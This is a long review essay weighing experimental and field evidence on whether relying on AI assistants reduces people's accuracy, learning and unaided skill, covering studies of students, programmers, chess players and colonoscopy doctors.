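People's confidence didn't indicate who had gone wrong. Those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77 percent versus 65 percent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident.

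People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more asked it more often and followed its wrong answers more. People who enjoy effortful thinking asked it less often and did better when it was set to be wrong, but once they had asked, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Their advantage may have come largely from trying the puzzles themselves.

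In the later experiments, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, or paid them for right answers and told them how they had done on each puzzle. Overall accuracy changed, but wrong advice still lowered it.

### When deferring makes sense

Following a system that is usually right may be good judgment. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically superior. Their data give this view some support. Even with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people averaged about 51 percent correct, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. The participants also had good reason to expect right answers, because the researchers had to instruct the chatbot to give wrong ones.

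Overruling a system improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the system when they disagree. That depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. In the first experiment, people rejected about 7 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, most of those rejections are justified. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong 1 percent of the time, they would reject about 36 right answers for every wrong one they rejected.

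Deferring makes sense when the system is more accurate than the user at that kind of task, the user can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and the user only wants the result. Users may well be unable to spot wrong answers because earlier deferring left them out of practice, so deferring can be rational now even if the habit that led to it was a mistake.

The case for deferring is weaker when the user has relevant information that the system lacks. A carpenter may know that a wall is crooked when the assistant's instructions are for a straight one. The case is also weaker when the task is unlike the ones that led the user to trust the system. An assistant that has answered a hundred simple questions correctly may still get a difficult one wrong, and the user is less likely to notice that error. And if an organisation employs someone to give a second opinion, that person can't just repeat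 the first one, however accurate it usually is.

The argument also assumes that the user wants the right answer and nothing more, which isn't true of a pupil practising for an exam.

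## Does help from AI leave people less able to work alone?

A pupil who practises for an exam with an AI assistant will have to sit the exam alone, so researchers test how well people work without the assistant. They randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then give everyone the same test with no help. If the AI group does worse, the help probably caused it, provided that no other difference between the groups arose during the study.

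### Fractions without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and then took a test of three more. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, but the researchers removed it without warning before the test. They had given the model each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. People in both groups could skip any problem, and anyone who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

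| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved: AI group, control group | Test problems skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The two groups in the first experiment were no longer comparable by the time of the test, so the 17-point gap is less alarming than it looks. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed most of the people who couldn't do fractions from the control group but left most of them in the AI group.

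This could explain the whole gap between the groups. If the same share of the AI group would have failed the hurdle working alone, about 44 of the 185 people analysed in that group should have been excluded. Suppose the other 141 did exactly as well on the test as the control group. The 44 would then account for the whole gap if they solved about 3 percent of the test problems. People who can't solve three fraction problems out of 12 might not do much better than that, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

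Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, or tried to, and the researchers excluded people based only on those problems and an attention check. They removed about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically significant. It was seven points among people who had solved all three easy problems, although the sizes reported for that subgroup don't quite add up. On a test of three problems, six points is about one extra failure for every five or six people.

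The test also closely resembled the practice, and its first problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was one everyone had already been given. People in the control group had either solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while someone who had copied the answer might have barely looked at it. So part of the gap may come from memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions.

### Less able, or less willing?

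A person can fail a test problem because they don't know how to solve it or because they don't try. The paper's title claims both kinds of effect, but in the fractions experiments the evidence that people try less is weaker. In the repaired experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in how people used the assistant may have hidden an effect. They may be right, but the clear difference in skipping on fractions still comes only from the experiment with the faulty exclusions.

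The reading experiment supports the claim better. People answered five multiple-choice questions about short texts, with or without the AI assistant, then three more alone. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Answers given within five seconds counted as skips, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. Five questions are too few for people to lose reading ability or for the control group to gain much from practice, so reduced effort is a more natural explanation for a 13-point gap than reduced skill.

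Liu and colleagues propose that people try less because instant answers change their sense of how long a task ought to take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Another possible explanation is the design of the experiment. People received the same pay whatever they answered, and a tool that had been doing the job for them was removed without notice. Some may have been annoyed and wanted to finish. The researchers tried to allow for this in the second and third experiments by giving the control group a sidebar and removing that too. But the sidebar held only worked examples they had already seen, or general tips about reading, and few people would miss those as much as an assistant that could give them every answer.

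All three tests also came within minutes of the help. They can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

People in online experiments may also ignore instructions. In pilots of the programming experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and around a quarter still did after more explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI or a calculator, and made them enter answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. If some people cheated on the test, the true gap could be larger or smaller than reported, depending on which group cheated more.

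### Learning something new

People in the fraction experiments already had some skill, whereas Shen and Tamkin studied people who were new to the task. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. All of them had written instructions and web search, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

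The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had typically run into three errors in their own work, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Fixing them was probably what Bjork and Bjork call a desirable difficulty. None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one it already had.

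The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Some people in it spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask and typing it. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task and four of the 26 without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, apparently because Python details unrelated to Trio slowed the others down. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details before the main study.

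Shen and Tamkin's experiment also used a chat window, which is an old-fashioned way to program with AI. They expect coding agents, which need far less from the user, to do more harm to learning. That seems likely, and agents would presumably also save more time, but the experiment didn't test either.

Participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible. The result therefore describes what people learn while trying to get a task done, and a good deal of learning at work happens this way. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for years might have used the same assistant differently.

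Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested people after a much longer delay. 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Barcaui randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT however they liked and half to use no AI. After 45 days, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right, and the others got 68.5 percent.

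The ChatGPT group had also spent much less time preparing, 3.2 hours on average against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. Barcaui attributes the remaining 6.5 points to harm from AI beyond the shorter hours. But ChatGPT is probably why those students studied less, so separating its effect from that of study time is artificial. For a student, the relevant trade-off is 11 points lost for 2.6 hours saved. Some students would accept that, and others could have spent one of the saved hours revising.

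The experiment is also less informative about forgetting than it looks. Students were not tested straight after the presentations, and Barcaui's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100 percent. Students who used ChatGPT may therefore have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate as the control group. The test covered the whole set of topics, although each student had prepared only one. Nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI, though secret use would more likely have hidden a difference between the groups than created one.

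The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), provides less evidence about unaided performance than any of these. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, on 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Signals from different parts of the brain were least connected in the ChatGPT users, as one would expect if the tool was doing some of the work. Lower connectivity while using ChatGPT doesn't show that people have become less able to write without it.

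The better test came in a fourth session, when people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, and some of them switched the other way, from no tools to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites it as related evidence that AI may weaken later writing without help, which is about as strong a claim as the study supports.

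### Tutors that hold back the answer

In most of these experiments, the assistant gave a complete answer to anyone who asked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared that kind of assistant with a more careful one among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each class was randomly assigned to practise with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and withhold answers, or with only their notes and textbook.

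| Practice with | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Both tutors raised practice scores, but GPT Base lowered scores by 5.4 points, or 17 percent, on the exam, which pupils took alone. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its pupils' exam scores were almost the same as those of pupils who had practised without AI.

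Pupils with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have otherwise. If an assistant had asked either group whether its help was working, it would have got the wrong answer.

The two tutors differed in the information they were given as well as in whether they offered hints or answers. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while GPT Base had neither. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" So GPT Base may have harmed pupils by giving wrong answers as well as by giving answers at all.

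To test whether GPT Base's errors explained the harm, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to the similar practice problem and checked how often GPT Base got that one wrong. They conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used it as a crutch. Their estimates weakly support this. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated harm is 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total, but the standard error is 2.7 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that an unrestricted, unreliable tutor did harm, but it is less clear how much harm the tutor would have done had it been reliable. This matters because current models rarely fail at school mathematics.

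Other trials have found no harm, or a benefit. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those with no help improved by 1.85 percent. Hints written by human tutors led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Barcaui cites a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which students with ChatGPT's help programmed about as well as those who worked independently.

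Part of the disagreement comes from what the control groups had. A person who is stuck and gets no help learns little, so nearly any decent explanation will look good in comparison. AI faced a harder comparison in Bastani's study, where the control group had a textbook and their notes, and in Liu's, where they saw the solution whenever they got a problem wrong. An assistant could easily be better than no help but worse than a textbook.

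It also matters whether a study looks for harm or for a lasting gain. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants used AI to do data science they couldn't otherwise do, and could no longer do it once the AI was gone. Wiles and colleagues compared this to an exoskeleton. The consultants hadn't learned how to do the work, but they hadn't become worse at anything either, which may be fine for a consultant who needs only one analysis.

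Differences in subject or technology don't obviously explain the mixed results either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no statistically significant variation by discipline, intervention length, task type or model version. Results with ChatGPT-4 didn't differ reliably from results with ChatGPT-3.5, even though the newer model reasons better. A meta-analysis can miss differences when it has few studies of each kind, but this one gives no reason to expect a more capable assistant to teach better.

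### What people did with the help

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61 percent) said they used it mainly to get answers, 27 percent said they used it for hints or clarification, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it. On the test, those who said they used it mainly for answers solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who said they used it for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the control group, who solved 77 percent and skipped 7 percent.

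This suggests that asking AI for answers causes the harm, but people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, and those who chose hints may have been more motivated or better at fractions. Liu and colleagues report that the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but they warn that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

The people who ignored the assistant show why the warning is needed. They solved 89 percent of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. Not using the assistant can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they must already have differed from the control group in a way that three easy problems failed to reveal. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

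In the randomised comparison, the AI group as a whole scored six points lower than the control group. This allows a rough check on the 12-point gap between the control group and the 61 percent of the AI group who mainly sought answers. If using the assistant for hints did neither harm nor good, the answer-seekers must have lost about ten points on average (6 ÷ 0.61), so seeking answers may have caused most of the gap. Their loss would be larger than ten points if hints helped a little and smaller if hints did some harm.

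Shen and Tamkin looked more closely at what people did. They watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average time, minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
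| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |

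The groups are very small, with only two people in the one that scored best and seven in the largest. Shen and Tamkin also formed the groups after the experiment, so sorting the two dozen people differently might have produced different averages. The table is more useful for suggesting which habits to look for than for estimating how much any of them affects scores.

The contrast between two groups of programmers is still suggestive. Those who delegated the work averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while those who generated code and then studied it averaged 86 percent. Both groups made the same first request, so a detector that looked only at that request would treat them alike.

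The other contrast is with the programmers who kept asking for fixes. They took the longest and learned the least, so time spent is a poor sign of thinking. Each request was smaller than asking for the whole program, but the assistant was diagnosing the errors. Typing is a poor sign too, since people who typed out the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

Wu and colleagues tried to measure the thinking more directly. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles, each of which gave five clues to the order of six objects. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help lost them a fraction of a point and revealed the correct place of one object, chosen at random. The help came from a program that was always right, so errors couldn't confuse the results as they did with GPT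 Base.

The researchers randomly varied the price of help. People asked for it 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it cost nearly twice as much. Between the first and last phases, people without help gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help 1.66 and those with cheap help 1.32. This is the order one would expect if help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). On the final puzzles, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had help.

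Wu and colleagues then calculated each person's *solo share*, the fraction of their time on a puzzle that they spent working before first asking for help, or 100 percent if they never asked. People with higher solo shares improved more, after adjusting for their initial skill. One extra minute of solo work out of the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers on the final puzzles. The number of times people asked for help was unrelated to improvement.

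This result is promising for detecting substitution, because an assistant can count requests much more easily than it can tell whether the user was thinking before making them. But it is fragile. The 95 percent interval for the effect of solo share only just excludes zero, and solo share predicted the final results of people left out of the fitting only slightly better than the number of requests did. People who persevered alone may have been more motivated, which would also help them improve. And users may not have spent the time before a request thinking.

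### Which difference matters, and does it cause the harm?

The best predictor of good outcomes across these studies is whether users do the central reasoning themselves, either before they get help or by working through the answer afterwards. How often they use AI seems to matter less. This matches older research on help-seeking. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), executive help can speed up a task but goes with poorer learning afterwards.

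In all of those comparisons, people chose how to use the help, so none of them can show that changing a user's habits would change what they learn. Showing that requires someone other than the user to decide how the help is used. A chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani comes closest. They trained more than 200 students from chess clubs for three months, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The students played against an engine set to their own level, on an app that identified critical positions and offered automatic tips, as Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview*. Half the students, chosen at random, could also ask at any time to see the best move.

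Students with only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, while those who could also ask for moves improved by 30 percent. The difference remained in tests weeks later. Students who could ask for moves did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. Strong players also overused this help. Students who played for enjoyment relied on it somewhat less, but still too much.

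The chess players knew that using the button was harmful, but they still pressed it in difficult positions. One student told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", and others said it had made chess less enjoyable. Telling the pupils in Turkey about the harm might have been enough, since they hadn't noticed any, but the chess players were already aware of it.

Both groups received the same automatic tips, so the experiment isolates the effect of on-demand answers better than the comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor does. It is good evidence that access to them can cause people to learn less over months. It doesn't show that AI made anyone worse at chess, since both groups improved and neither trained without AI. The students with the button may still have learned more than they would have with no tips.

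There is also direct evidence that prompting people to reason helps them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which asking learners to explain the material to themselves led to moderate improvements. Because the learners were asked to do this rather than choosing to, their own motivation is a less likely explanation for the improvements.

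There is fairly good causal evidence that easy access to complete answers can reduce learning and that getting people to reason can increase it. The evidence is much weaker on how much a particular user would benefit. If one of Liu's answer-seekers had asked for hints instead, they might have gained most of the 11 points that separated the two groups, or they might be someone who learns little from hints. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same reliable assistant and randomly assign them to get hints or answers.

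## Have heavy users lost skills outside the laboratory?

The experiments on AI help last from minutes to months, but much of the worry is about years of everyday use. Few field studies measure people's skills before they used AI, test them later without it, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

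The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the mix of patients also changed. Later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't make the fall smaller. The reason for the colonoscopy is harder to adjust for, because the records omit it for more than a third of patients.

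A patient's reason for having a colonoscopy can greatly affect how likely doctors are to find polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found sizeable polyps in 56 percent of patients who came for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those who came with symptoms. At those rates, a change in patients could explain the whole fall in Poland only if more than a fifth of all patients had shifted from the first group to the second, so it more likely explains part of the fall. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends and seasonal variation as other possible explanations, which the Polish researchers could not rule out because they had no centres without AI for comparison.

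Pedersen and colleagues also looked for a loss of skill by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
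| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of up to about five percentage points. The estimated fall in the Polish study is six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, so a real fall of three or four points would fit both studies.

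The two studies also tested somewhat different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear over time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing the ability to see adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues also found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they used AI.

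The size of the polyps may also matter. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so they probably missed mainly less serious ones, and the Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors were still learning, which makes their results hard to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and the extra practice could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

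Even a real loss of skill might be an acceptable trade-off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe *skill reallocation*, in which doctors spend less time practising tasks that a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

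In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating". They also pointed out that a loss of skill could distort trials of the AI. If doctors get worse at working without AI because they use it on other days, comparing days with AI to days without it will make the AI look better than it is.

### Pupils who hand over their homework

The largest study of everyday use, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The records contain marks for homework and monthly closed-book exams, and the time between opening each homework assignment and handing it in. A survey in June 2025 asked pupils when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 percent had started by then.

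Because pupils started at different times, the researchers could use a *difference-in-differences* design. For pupils who started in a given month, they calculated how much scores had changed since the month before, then subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who had not started by the end of the study:

(users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

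On a scale where 100 is the average exam score without AI, AI users' scores fell from about 100 to about 80 within six months, while non-users' scores stayed near 100. Meanwhile, the users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45.

The design assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel if nobody had used AI. That is plausible because, before they started using AI, future users had almost the same scores and trends as pupils who never used it. The top third of pupils were also slightly more likely to use AI than the bottom third, and they lost more.

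A pupil might still lose interest in school and turn to AI in the same month, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of losing interest. But Strömberg and colleagues found only five pupils whose scores fell by more than 20 percent over six months without AI. Such falls were also rare in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone in the county was using AI. Sudden loss of interest therefore can't explain much of the average effect.

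The starting dates are less convincing. Pupils reported them from memory, although teachers had told them to check when they registered for each tool. The researchers estimate that in early 2023, pupils who had used AI for five months were already scoring about 25 percent lower. Those pupils would have started around September or October 2022, but ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, came out the following August. It is hard to see what AI could have been doing their homework in autumn 2022. Too few pupils reported starting this early to account for the main result, but their answers are a reason to doubt the other dates too.

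The effect is also surprisingly large. Pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on homework, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20 percent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils probably handed over other schoolwork as well, and that they learned less in class because they had skipped the practice. Both are possible. Pupils who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5 percent, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent, which is consistent with a real effect of AI. But an average loss of 20 percent across a whole county should be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on the figure.

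American data that don't rely on people's memories support part of this account. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to work on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, learning time on the word problems fell by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students. There was no detectable drop among fifth graders. This is good evidence that many students changed how they study, although students who spend less time don't necessarily learn less.

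In China, the losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework very quickly. After more than five months of AI use, 81 percent of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. These users got high marks for homework but very low marks in exams. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their scores before AI had been about average.

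That doesn't prove that spending longer protected the slower pupils, because they chose how long to spend and may have had stricter parents or known better how to use AI. It also doesn't show that AI helped them learn. According to the commentary *the 50 percent problem*, some readers saw a benefit in a chart where AI users with the longest homework times got unusually high exam scores. But Strömberg told the commentary's author that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes or more on homework, each in a single month.

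### Programmers with the same habits and different results

Few schools or websites know when their users started using AI, so it would be useful to infer this from how people work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tried to do this for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests. The site records every attempt at a problem but not who or what wrote it.

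Yao looked for three signs of AI use in the practice records: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure. Yao combined them into one score, the *AI-prompt signature*. Code from an AI model often works the first time, but when it fails, a user who didn't write it may be unable to fix it quickly.

For most users, a signature one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. For users who had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants work under supervision without AI, the same difference was associated with only about four fewer points, which could easily be due to chance.

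Yao argues that two kinds of user can produce the signature. Some let AI write their solutions and learn little, while others use it for hints and explanations but still do the work. Both solve problems in fewer attempts, but only the second group is likely to get through qualifying rounds without AI, so few finalists would be people who had let AI write their solutions.

If this is right, studies of successful professionals could make AI look safer than it is. People who pass a difficult exam without AI are the ones who kept their skills while using it, and a study of only these people would miss those who lost theirs.

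Some of the data fit the argument. The difference between finalists and other users was close to zero among people who joined the site before 2019 and largest among those who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021. Among these newer users who reached the ICPC, a larger shift towards the signature was associated with slightly better team results. Each standard deviation of shift corresponded to about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with a team average of 4.8. That estimate is based on only 67 people, and its statistical significance depends on the method.

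However, the signature may not measure AI use well. Programmers who think carefully and test their code before submitting it would also need fewer attempts. Yao found no sudden change in practice when ChatGPT came out. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021 had about the same first-attempt success as those who joined later, when compared at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the newest and oldest users was largest on fairly difficult problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have been most useful.

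The contrast between the two groups is fragile too. Finalists were more likely to drop out of the analysis because they had stopped practising. When Yao used a looser definition of an active user, a stronger signature was associated with slower improvement among finalists as well. Among other users, those whose own signature grew stronger over time didn't improve any less, though one would expect them to if a change in habits was causing the harm. Yao calls the contrast suggestive. It gives a plausible reason why the same habits could accompany learning in one person but not in another, but the evidence that AI caused either outcome is weak.

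### What surveys of heavy users leave out

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework.

Other surveys had similar results. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, found that knowledge workers with more confidence in AI engaged in less critical thinking during their tasks. Gerlich (2025) reported that more frequent users of AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. In an interview study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, educators often reported seeing "cognitive atrophy".

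A pattern like this can appear even if AI has no effect on anybody. Suppose that, before any of them use AI, 50 students like to understand their coursework and 50 just want to finish it. If 20 of the first group and 40 of the second become heavy users, two-thirds of the heavy users will just want to finish, compared with a quarter of the other 40 students. A survey would then find that heavy users care much less about understanding.

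Low skill or low confidence could produce the same pattern. A student who struggles with essays has more reason to ask for help and will also score lower on a test of reasoning about texts. In the memory experiments, low confidence led people to use more reminders, but in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, the students who felt most capable with computers were more prone to disengage.

Choudhuri's team used a statistical model in which trusting AI leads students to use it, and using it leads them to think less. But they took the direction of these effects from theory, and answers collected at one time can't show which came first. To find out, they would have to survey the same students again later, preferably after some had changed how much they used AI for reasons unrelated to their attitude to studying.

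Thinking less while using AI also doesn't show that someone has become less able to think. People are poor judges of how AI has affected their learning, as the Turkish pupils were, so heavy users' reports of no decline are not much more informative than reports of decline.

Educators can compare many students, but this year's class isn't made up of the same people as last year's. They may also miss a real decline. In Strömberg and colleagues' data, homework was improving at the same time, and each teacher saw only one subject, where a drop as large as the average effect of AI wasn't unusual even among pupils who didn't use it.

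A large sample doesn't solve these problems. Sarah Baldeo's study of 1,923 adults who used AI for work-like tasks received wide coverage after a journal published it in April 2026. The journal is now investigating the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Critics, including Sandra Grinschgl, who ran the picture-copying experiments, say some of the reported results appear mathematically impossible. Baldeo has attributed a mismatch in one chart to a rendering error, given the journal proof of ethics approval, and said the paper doesn't claim to show cognitive decline. The paper's title mentions cognitive harm, but the experiments measured confidence and reliance on AI.

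### Losing a skill and never learning it

The field evidence is stronger for failing to learn a skill than for losing one. The monthly exams in China mostly tested recent lessons, so pupils who did badly had probably never learned the material.

The entrance exams for high school and college support this interpretation. They cover several years of work, and the estimated effect on them took about two years to reach its full size, 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college. Scores should fall slowly like this if pupils kept their older knowledge but learned less of each new topic. If AI were making them forget what they already knew, scores should have fallen sooner, because much of the material came from before they started using it. This evidence is weaker than that from the monthly exams, however, because most pupils' records contained no earlier entrance exam to compare with.

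The Codeforces results also concern learning. Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, and the average user's rating rose in both groups. Even if the signature does measure AI use, it was associated with slower progress rather than decline.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning at work. Yao describes a call centre where workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, juniors who had used AI did no better on average than the control group when they later worked without it. But their scores were more often either poor or good, so AI may have helped some of them learn and done the work for others. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach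 and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, although the study covered only six doctors.

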